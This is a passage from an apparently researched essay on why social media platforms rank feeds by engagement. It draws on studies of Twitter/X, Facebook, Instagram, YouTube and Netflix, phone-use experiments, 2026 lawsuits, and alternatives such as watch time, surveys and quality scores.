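They also prove that engagement is a nearly perfect guide to what benefits the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always between 1.9 and 2.1, and the user views ten items in the feed that is best for them. If the platform maximises engagement instead, the user loses at most about 2.1 units of benefit out of roughly 10. Nearly all of that maximum loss comes from the small differences in value, so the second condition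 is quite strict.

A platform can look for signs of which situation it is in. If surveys show that people are less satisfied after longer sessions, that suggests high moreishness. If fewer people visit after a change to the platform but those who do stay longer, that also suggests high moreishness. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching without deciding to, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

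The model may be too favourable to platforms in one respect, because it assumes that users correctly predict their own behaviour and so never keep visiting an app that makes them worse off on average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay little attention to how habits form. Such people could keep opening an app well after users in the model would quit.

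### Recommending something the user will actually choose

Engagement is a doubtful guide, but recommending whatever is best for people can also fail. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation*, with a story about one of themselves. The first DVD that author ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours. The author returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

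In their model, every option has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants to get out of it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The table uses invented values and a weight of 0.25 on enrichment.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
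| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

Suppose the user's alternative is another app, which gives them an enrichment of 1. If the platform recommends the documentary, they leave for the other app. If it recommends the popular science show, they stay and get 5. If it then adds the cat video to the list, they pick that and get 2, so an extra recommendation can do harm. For a student who would otherwise study, the popular science show is a bad recommendation, because it gives them 5 when studying would give them 9. The platform should show this student the documentary, which they will ignore, or nothing.

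Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, at each step, the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment after allowing for what the user might do instead. In their simulations, this strategy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation alone or enrichment alone. When the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks also did better than recommending by ratings or by enrichment alone, because it kept people away from those alternatives.

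All of this evidence comes from simulated choices. One test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but Anwar and colleagues had to generate the data on what users were offered and clicked. The model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people pick what to watch, better than it suits a feed where they see a post as soon as it appears.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

The most direct comparison of engagement with stated preference comes from Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets in random order. Each person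 rated both sets, so differences between people can't explain the result. Some people took part more than once, making 1,730 sessions in all.

The algorithm's political tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other side.

| Political tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
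| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

After reading the tweets the algorithm selected, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. (A standard deviation measures how much answers ordinarily vary, and 0.2 is usually considered a small effect.) These are reactions to single tweets, so they don't show a lasting change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other.

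Milli and colleagues also asked whether people wanted to see each tweet. Overall, people said they wanted to see the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The overall gain is very small for an algorithm that has a large effect on how long people spend on Twitter. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, we would expect a much bigger difference in their answers.

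The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents did not fall.

This side effect may be avoidable. Participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. Milli and colleagues tried breaking the ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. The resulting feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, with far less divisive content and without reinforcing echo chambers. A real platform should have more room to do this, because it has thousands of candidate posts instead of 20, perhaps including some civil ones from the other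 side.

The participants were crowd workers willing to install a browser extension, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Americans in general. The audit also can't measure how the algorithm changes what people write. If people had already learned to write angry tweets because the algorithm rewarded such tweets, the chronological feed contained them too, and the comparison understates the algorithm's effect.

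More recent work examines people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch they found to people's engagement itself pulling in conflicting directions, as the two-selves model would predict.

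### Paying people to use their phones less

A sceptic may put little weight on survey answers because people have nothing at stake when they give them. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that used money and behaviour instead. About 2,000 American adults installed an Android app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media, although much browser use is not.

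They tested for the two things economists mean by addiction. One is habit formation, where using something today makes people use it more later. The other is a self-control problem, where people plan to cut down and then don't.

To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This alone doesn't show that anyone was worse off before, because people also form habits they are glad to have.

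To test for self-control problems, the experiment let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and were hard to override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% used the feature, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks. If people always chose what they preferred, they would have no reason to pay to restrict their own choices.

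Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than twice the reduction they observed when people set limits. Some gap is expected, since people can set limits that are too generous. But the researchers also helped participants choose limits that matched their ideal use, and they think offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

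Participants also varied widely around this average. For 22% of participants, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day, and for 13% they added more than 100. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42% wanted no change and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

People can use something too much and still be glad it exists. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the benefit people get from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. On these figures, people do want to use social media, but less than their engagement implies.

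### Platforms that their own users wish away

Those estimates of benefit typically measure what a person would pay to keep access, or would accept to give it up, while everybody else keeps using the platform, so they can record a benefit even when the platform makes that person worse off. Suppose a student would pay $10 for an app not to exist for anyone. All her friends use it, and being the only one without it would leave her $50 worse off than if the app didn't exist. Using it leaves her $10 worse off, so she would pay up to $40 to keep her account. The standard measure records that $40 as a benefit, although the app has made her $10 worse off.

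Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with TikTok and Instagram by running experiments in which American college students' answers had real consequences. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample as more than 1,000 students. On the standard measure, both platforms benefited the students, but the result turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use a platform while others do. According to a summary by the Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, almost all users in the sample would pay for access given how popular the platforms are, yet large numbers wished the platforms didn't exist.

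The student in the example has no self-control problem and correctly picks the better of her two options, but her choice is still no evidence that the app is good for her. Measuring more carefully what each person does can't reveal whether it is, because she wants everybody to change what they do.

College students probably feel more pressure to be where their friends are than most adults do, so the result may not carry over to older users or to platforms where people mostly watch strangers. The result also concerns whether a platform should exist rather than how it should rank its feed, and students could remain in the same trap even if the feed were ranked by something other than engagement.

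### How good is the case for trusting choices?

The evidence here supports the view that engagement carries real information about what people want. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. Milli and colleagues don't want platforms to stop using engagement, since it is more plentiful than survey data. In the two-selves model, maximising engagement is close to ideal under some conditions. These are good reasons to keep engagement as one input to a ranking formula. They don't justify maximising it without checking whether users benefit, because the same model shows that engagement can rise while the benefit to the user falls.

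A second defence is that people's statements are no more trustworthy than their clicks. People may describe who they would like to be, or give the answer that sounds respectable, and then return *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched. Anwar and colleagues allow for some of this, since temptation in their model can influence ratings as well as choices, though less strongly. The objection is strongest against general questions such as "Do you want more educational content?" It is weaker against the Twitter audit, where people judged specific tweets they had just read. They also favoured tweets from their own side, which is odd if they were mainly trying to look open-minded. The objection barely applies to the experiment with time limits, where people used the apps less once they could set limits, and were willing to pay to keep that feature. Those choices are revealed preferences too, and they conflict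 with the ones in the engagement data.

The most serious objection is that overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones, which no amount of data could confirm. The deliberate self can be wrong. Someone who meant to leave a party at ten but stayed until one may be right to be glad they stayed. A platform that decides which of a user's wishes are authentic also gains a good deal of power over that user.

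The objection is a serious one against a compulsory time limit for all adults, since about four in ten participants in the phone experiment wanted no change, but a weak one against limits that people set for themselves. Self-set limits are closer to what Allcott and colleagues have in mind when they say that interventions should preserve users' agency. The difficulty with them is practical, because most users ignore the controls they already have, and the 89% take-up in the experiment came after researchers had guided people through the process.

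The objection to changing the ranking formula is weaker than it looks. A platform that picks 50 posts out of thousands is already deciding what people will choose from. Weighting posts by predicted clicks favours users' impulses, just as another formula might favour their considered choices. A user who wants to be left alone has a better case for a chronological feed, or for a choice of feeds, than for engagement ranking.

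In the collective trap, the students who wish TikTok didn't exist want relief from a burden that other people's choices impose on them, so paternalism isn't the issue. They are like residents who want less traffic on their street but drive to work themselves. Acting on their wish would still override the users who are happy with TikTok as it is.

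## Why platforms keep returning to engagement

Platforms have known for years that engagement is a flawed guide to what people want. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Yet Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, LinkedIn and Reddit all moved to ranking by predicted engagement after using something else, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Reddit did so as recently as 2021. One explanation is that they have no real alternative:

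1. A ranking system that learns from data needs a number to learn from.
2. The platform must be able to observe that number for each post, soon after showing it, cheaply and in huge quantities.
3. Engagement meets these demands better than anything else.
4. Ranking by engagement also raises retention and revenue.
5. A company or team that gives it up alone loses out to those that keep it.
6. So platforms will keep returning to engagement, whatever anyone thinks of it.

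### What a learned ranking system needs

A machine-learning model improves by comparing its predictions with what happened, so it needs a measurable outcome. A feed doesn't have to use such a model, though. A chronological feed needs only the time of each post. Sill, a news aggregator that appears in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, shows the links that are trending in a user's own network. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the number of shares as a proxy for quality. But shares are also a form of engagement, and Sill only differs in counting past shares instead of predicting future ones.

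Platforms need a number they can observe for each post, which rules out most of the things people care about. Suppose a platform wants to know whether a particular post makes people more likely to return next month. Say 90% would return anyway, and seeing the post raises that to 90.01%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the platform would need about 140 million people who see the post and another 140 million who don't. By contrast, it can tell within seconds whether somebody liked the post.

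However, only the predictions in the value model need this kind of data. The model has perhaps a few dozen weights, which a platform can adjust using slower and scarcer evidence, such as an occasional survey. So the engineering argument is a good reason to expect platforms to predict engagement, but a much weaker reason to expect them to treat it as the goal.

Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute say that platforms use surveys too but put far more emphasis on predicted engagement because it generates so much more data. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, so a model trained on it mostly learns the habits of the most active people. They add that anyone who wants attention can game engagement. Surveying randomly chosen users reduces both problems. Platforms can also combine surveys with engagement, and many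 already add survey predictions and quality scores to their formulas.

### What happened when platforms switched the ranking off

The best evidence that engagement ranking helps a business comes from experiments in which some users got a roughly chronological feed instead. When Facebook tried this in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Later comparisons ran longer.

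| Users on a chronological feed | Change in use | Change in what they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, three months in 2020 | 20% less time | Share of untrustworthy content up 70% |
| Instagram, three months in 2020 | 10% less time | Share of untrustworthy content up 20% |
| Twitter, a group kept since 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day | Rate of "marginally abusive" posts up about 8% |

The changes in content are relative, so a share of 2% that rises by 70% becomes 3.4%. The Facebook and Instagram figures come from *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a study of the 2020 US election led by Andrew Guess. The chronological feeds also contained more political content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook.

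These experiments provide convincing evidence about how much people use a platform. Use fell in every one, and Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have also seen lower retention for months or years. The experiments measured only the effect on people who switched. If everyone had switched, people would probably also have received fewer comments on their own posts, giving them another reason to visit less.

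They are less convincing about content, because no platform compared pure engagement ranking with a pure chronological feed. The ranked feeds also used many other terms, including quality scores, and the chronological feeds typically kept some filters. The rise in untrustworthy content may therefore have come from removing the quality scores rather than the engagement predictions.

The timing of the 2020 study adds to this doubt, because Facebook had unusually strong reasons to keep unreliable news out of its ranked feed around a presidential election. Any extra filtering in those months would have left less unreliable news in the ranked feed than usual, making the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

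The participants had also used ranked feeds before the study began, so it could only show what happens when somebody leaves one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching in both directions. In 2023 X let people choose between the ranked and chronological feeds, and 76% of the participants were on the ranked one. The researchers paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, so they relied on participants' own reports of how much they used X.

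Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered their engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The true difference between the two effects may be smaller, because their plausible ranges overlap (0.03 to 0.25 for the increase, and roughly zero to 0.12 for the decrease).

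The political results were more lopsided. Switching the ranked feed on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off had no detectable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that people kept following those accounts after leaving the feed. The same thing could happen with engagement. Someone who leaves a ranked feed after several years still follows the accounts it helped them find, so an experiment that switches the feed off would understate how much it had contributed to engagement. Another possible explanation for the lopsided results is that people who had chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, responded differently from everyone else.

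There is good evidence that engagement ranking raises retention, at least compared with showing the newest posts first, which is a weak baseline. The experiments don't show that engagement ranking beats every other kind of ranking, and use of X rose in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a set of field experiments with alternative feeds. These comparisons also don't include revenue figures, although a platform that sells advertising will normally earn less if people see 38% fewer posts.

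### Which harms a company would fix on its own

People who run platforms usually care less about engagement than about whether users keep coming back. Listed platforms typically report active users to shareholders, not total likes or comments. When YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks in 2012, it accepted a short-term drop in clicks and saw retention rise in the long run. On this view, engagement is a means to retention, and a company would give up a good deal of engagement to keep its users. This is not always true, since by 2020 Facebook counted a loss of "meaningful social interactions" against a change in its own right. Engagement can also bring back people other than the one who engages, because a comment gives whoever wrote the post a reason to return.

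If a company's goal is retention, then without outside pressure it will mostly fix the harms that drive users away. Which harms do so depends on how several properties of a post are correlated. In the table, retention means how much seeing a post raises the chance that the user keeps coming back. Sensitive content means posts that may offend or do harm, such as nudity, abuse and extremely partisan politics.

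| | Engagement | Quality score | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention** | Positive | Positive | About zero |
| **Engagement** | | Negative | Positive |
| **Quality score** | | | About zero |

Engagement and quality both correlate with retention but not with each other. Clickbait is the standard example of engagement without quality. A headline such as "You won't believe what this doctor found" gets a click and then disappoints the reader, who has slightly less reason to open the app tomorrow. An angry partisan post also gets a reaction, but it gives its readers roughly what they came for.

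Reasonable evidence supports the entries on quality. A Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's scale. Facebook also kept a random group of users on a formula with fewer quality terms. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than the others.

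The negative relationship between engagement and quality is easy to exaggerate. Suppose a platform shows a post if it is either engaging or good. Any post people see that isn't engaging must then be good, so the two properties will be negatively related among those posts even if they are unrelated among all posts. The workshop participants in Cunningham and colleagues' report knew about this problem but still thought there was often a real negative relationship.

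An example with invented numbers shows what a company would do with these correlations. Suppose that, across all posts, retention has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement and 0.2 with quality, engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.3, and all three are normally distributed. If the platform adds quality to its ranking formula with 0.8 times the weight of engagement, the gain in retention from ranking rises by 42%, while the gain in engagement falls by 29%. A company that wants retention should make that trade without being asked.

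Suppose sensitive content has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement and zero with retention. A small penalty on it still improves retention, because some of the engagement these posts attract doesn't bring anyone back. The best penalty for retention is 0.3 times the weight on engagement. A penalty of 0.6 times that weight leaves retention the same as no penalty would, and any larger penalty reduces it. If the correlation with retention is 0.15 instead of zero, any penalty reduces retention, and the company would retain more users by promoting such posts.

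The true correlation is hard to determine. Platforms have often found that demoting sensitive content hurts retention, but the evidence for this is mostly the experience of people who have worked on ranking, and little has been published. Their experience is consistent with either a positive correlation or a correlation of zero with a heavy penalty.

A company that pursues retention should therefore reduce clickbait, spam and pages full of adverts, though perhaps slowly. It has much less reason to reduce hostility that its users tolerate or enjoy. It also has little reason to help the people in the phone experiment who used their apps more than they wanted to, so long as they kept coming back, or the students who wished TikTok didn't exist but would pay to keep their accounts. Platforms spend money on reducing sensitive content, but much of the pressure to do so comes from advertisers, app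 stores, journalists and regulators, and some from the consciences of their staff.

### Short tests and staff bonuses

A company that wants retention can still end up optimising for engagement, because its teams make most of the decisions and need results quickly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that a single platform may run thousands of short experiments a year, but that most platforms don't keep holdouts for longer than a quarter.

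A launch test of one or two weeks would have counted against YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, because its benefits took longer to appear. A short test can just as easily lead a platform to adopt a change it should reject. Facebook users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms were still more active after a month, so an ordinary launch test would probably have favoured removing those terms for everybody.

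Pay makes this worse. According to the institute, which talked to platform designers and product managers, companies often tie promotions and bonuses to growth in engagement. An employee whose bonus depends on this year's figures has little to gain from a change that takes two years to show results, and may have moved to another team by then. The institute doesn't publish figures on how many companies do this or how much money is involved.

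Running many short tests also exaggerates success. Suppose a team tests 100 changes that do nothing, and each test measures the effect on engagement with a typical error of 0.2%. The best of the 100 will appear to raise engagement by about 0.5%. The team launches it, reports the gain and may earn a bonus for it. A long holdout would show that engagement had not improved.

To run a long holdout, a company has to withhold every improvement from some of its users for a year or more, and a small platform may not have enough users to spare. Large platforms can do this, and some seem to come close already, since the team goals that Cunningham and colleagues describe depend on holdouts of 6 to 12 months. This doesn't quite fit the institute's account, perhaps because the institute looked at a wider range of companies. Either way, a large company that judges its staff on fast metrics could choose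 to judge them differently.

### Whether a company that changes alone loses out

People often argue that competition forces platforms to maximise engagement, because if Instagram becomes less gripping, its users will spend the time on TikTok instead and advertisers will follow them.

Cooper and Arnao argue that platforms rank by engagement because they face too little competition. Social media is free to use, so a company earns more by selling more of its users' attention to advertisers, rather than by charging users for a better feed. Users who dislike the feed can't easily leave, because their friends are there. Cooper and Arnao think that if users could leave easily, companies would have to design feeds around what users want.

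TikTok is the obvious test of whether competition would help, because it broke into the market. It did so with a feed that was very good at predicting engagement, and YouTube and Instagram then built similar ones. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok also relies on advertising, so it had the same incentives as its competitors. That is a fair reply but also a large concession. If new competitors that sell advertising intensify engagement ranking, competition alone won't fix the problem, and the source of revenue matters more than the number of companies.

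How much a company loses by acting alone also depends on how far it goes. Dropping ranking altogether reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20%, a loss no company would accept lightly. Companies lose much less from smaller changes, such as Facebook's 2018 formula, which somewhat reduced time on the platform but not the number of daily users. Competition therefore gives companies a strong reason not to abolish engagement ranking, but only a weak reason not to adjust it.

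### Instagram's defence

Some people in the industry reject critics' claim that platforms rank by engagement. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies at the time, call it an oversimplification in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*. They say that Instagram aims to create value for users, not to keep them on the app for as long as possible, and that a company that wants to last has to look after the health of its platform.

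They point out that Instagram does not recommend certain kinds of sensationalist or misleading content, however much engagement it attracts. Its formulas also differ between parts of the app. Stories favours close friends, Explore favours posts that are popular across Instagram, and Reels relies partly on surveys about what people find entertaining.

This is a good answer to the claim that Instagram ranks only by engagement, but a much weaker one to the claim that engagement largely determines the ranking. Arcamona and colleagues say that Stories identifies close friends partly from likes and direct messages, and that Explore measures popularity by how many people like, comment on, share or save a post, and how quickly. They also argue that ranking by topic makes content the driving factor instead of engagement, but a platform usually learns which topics somebody likes from what they watch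 and tap. They don't publish any weights, so a reader can't tell whether the surveys change the order of many posts or only a few.

Their claim about goals may well be sincere, and it fits the view that companies care more about retention than engagement. But retention can still differ from user value, as it does for someone who opens an app every day and wishes they didn't.

### Do subscription services escape?

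If advertising is the problem, services that charge their users should behave better, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute thinks they often do. Its examples are LinkedIn, where people pay to advance their careers, and the dating app Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted" and asks users how their dates went.

Both companies still have a reason to keep people using their platforms. LinkedIn also sells advertising, and Cunningham and colleagues list it among the platforms that rank primarily by predicted engagement. Hinge may lose two paying customers when two people meet on the app and fall in love. It benefits if they recommend the app to their friends, but it also has a reason to want some of its users to stay single longer.

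Netflix is a better test, because its users mostly pay a flat fee. Someone who watches 40 hours a month pays the same as someone who watches ten, so Netflix has less reason than YouTube to keep people watching longer each evening. But it needs people to renew, and it uses engagement to predict whether they will. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) describes engagement and the variety of what people watch as strong proxies for the value of recommendations to the firm, because both correlate with satisfaction and retention.

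Researchers built a statistical model of what two million American Netflix subscribers chose to watch from about 7,000 titles, and used it to estimate what would happen if the company replaced its recommender system.

| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

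Netflix didn't make any of these changes, so the figures depend on the model's accuracy. The researchers checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed some kinds of titles more or less often. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. Five of the six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Zielnicki and colleagues don't claim that the extra viewing made anyone better off.

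A subscription changes why a company wants engagement, but the company still needs a quick measure of whether a recommendation worked. Netflix can observe whether somebody watched the film it showed them tonight, but not whether showing it will make them renew in six months.

### What the courts have added to the price

Until recently, platforms did not have to pay for most of the harm their design did to users. American courts have begun to change this. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms, and found that they had failed to warn users adequately of the risks to minors. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this contributed to depression and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all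 charges*, the jury was not unanimous. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%.

Both companies dispute the verdict. Meta says teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In early June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, as the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. YouTube had also appealed by 15 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both appeals appear to be pending.

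Six million dollars is trivial for companies of this size, but the case was a test for many similar lawsuits. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) counts more than 3,300 in California's state courts alone. If each cost as much as KGM's, the total would be about $20 billion, though many will fail or settle for less. The companies have settled several cases rather than face a jury. Meta settled with both plaintiffs when a second Los Angeles trial was about to begin in late October, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

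Not every plaintiff gets this far. *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (Curley, 2026) reports that in November a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts. The largest penalty of the year, $25 billion against Meta in New Mexico, has little to do with engagement, because that case was about misleading users over data privacy and hate speech.

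The KGM verdict applies more directly to the features around a feed than to the ranking formula. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. To avoid that protection, KGM's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep people on a platform whatever the posts are about. A value model determines which posts people see, so a lawsuit over its weights would be much closer to the kind that Section 230 blocks.

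Meta's settlement with nearly every US state in August 2026, worth up to about $18 billion over ten years, has a similar emphasis. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026) lists terms including a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and night-time restrictions. Meta can still rank by engagement within those two hours. Teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, but few people change a default. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, and 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The term that lets parents make the unranked feed the default may therefore matter more.

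The settlement is also some of the best evidence that companies fear changing alone. According to The Standard, $5 billion of the payout depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements with the states. Meta would therefore pay more if its rivals accepted limits like its own, yet it publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt them. It may have wanted to look responsible, but it may also have expected to lose teenagers to apps without a two-hour limit. By early November neither company had joined.

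## Replacing engagement with watch time, quality scores or surveys

A platform that needs a quick measure for ranking content could at least use something better than clicks or comments. YouTube has twice changed its main measure in search of a better one, and each change fixed one fault but exposed another.

### From clicks to watch time to satisfaction

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team had set its system to maximise clicks. Views shot up, but Business Insider reports that the team came to think it had created a monster. A system that counts clicks treats a video as a success even if it isn't what the viewer was looking for. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, who clicks on one video after another of people talking about the match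 in their bedrooms before finding the footage.

In 2012 YouTube switched to maximising watch time. Views immediately fell by 20% and watch time rose. YouTube took the rise as a sign that viewers were happier (*Why We Focus on Watch Time*, 2012). That is weak evidence, because watch time should rise when a system starts to maximise it, whether or not anyone is happier. The company also had commercial reasons for the change, pointing out that more viewing meant more revenue and that households watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube "a lot of growing to do".

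Watch time dealt with misleading thumbnails, but it counts an hour that someone regrets the same as any other hour. Goodrow's own example is staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Later in 2012, some YouTube staff proposed a plan called "Nutritious and Delicious", which would use a "goodness score" to give certain videos more weight. According to NAB Amplify, which draws on a book by the journalist Mark Bergen, the plan stalled because the company was worried about Facebook and staff couldn't agree on what counted as nutritious.

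YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as "valued watchtime". A five-minute video rated five stars therefore counts for more than a 40-minute video rated three.

YouTube's account doesn't give a figure for the effect of this second change, and Mozilla doubts that satisfaction displaced engagement. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company had introduced a measure of that name but had not decided how it would work. YouTube had also introduced a measure of total time on the site, including time spent on comments.

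Satisfaction measures can favour false or harmful videos because the people who watch them are often fans. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who would have disliked the videos mostly weren't watching. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat, and says it still doesn't want to recommend it. Surveying viewers can't fix this, so YouTube also rates the videos themselves.

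### Quality scores

Cunningham and colleagues describe three ways to produce a quality score: paid raters can score an item, a model can learn to imitate the raters, or engineers can write a rule. YouTube combines the first two. Its raters consider whether a video delivers what it promises, what expertise the subject needs and the speaker's reputation, and a model trained on their judgements then scores videos across the whole site. YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories, in 2019. It says that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure depends on YouTube's own classifier, so it leaves out any borderline video the classifier missed.

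Some scores don't require anyone to judge whether a post is true. In 2019 Facebook found that many of the most popular pages aimed at African American, Christian and Native American users were run from abroad, mainly from Kosovo and Macedonia, by people who reposted whatever had already done well. A score for copied content catches these pages, whatever they post about.

Clicks are a particularly poor signal of whether a story is true. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains why with a small model. The reader gets as much interest as the headline promises if the publisher is honest, and none if the publisher made the story up. Readers can't tell which stories are made up, but they know that exciting headlines are more often false. Dishonest publishers move towards whichever headlines get the most clicks, until no kind of headline gets more clicks than another.

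| Interest promised | Share of such headlines that are false | Average interest delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 |

The figures illustrate the model with its one free number set to 2. Readers click on all three kinds equally often, so the click rate doesn't show which kind is mostly lies. A score that removed the false headlines would give readers 4 or 10 units of interest instead of the 2 they now get on average. Real readers are surely less shrewd than the model assumes, which would make clicks an even worse guide.

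### Two experiments that changed direction

The Facebook and YouTube experiments described earlier both measured how quality scores affect use over time. In Facebook's experiment, the "minimal integrity holdout", users whose feeds were ranked with fewer quality terms were slightly more active than everyone else after a month, but less active after two years. The biggest difference came from switching off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't say how large the effect was.

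YouTube tested a penalty on the tabloid-style videos it had noticed on people's homepages in 2015, and watch time fell by 0.5% before recovering within three months. YouTube's 2021 account omits the fall and reports a 0.5% rise over two and a half months. Both versions trace back to Goodrow. They could both be right, but it is a little suspicious that the fall and the rise are the same size.

A short launch test would have counted against the quality scores in both cases, probably because people take time to learn what a site is like. Somebody who clicks on bad headlines may be disappointed dozens of times before they open the app less often.

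The experiments may also understate the benefit of quality scores, because users inside and outside a holdout see posts from the same publishers. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't capture any improvement in what publishers make. Cunningham thinks this matters a lot, and that Facebook lost good creators to other platforms partly because it let copied posts spread.

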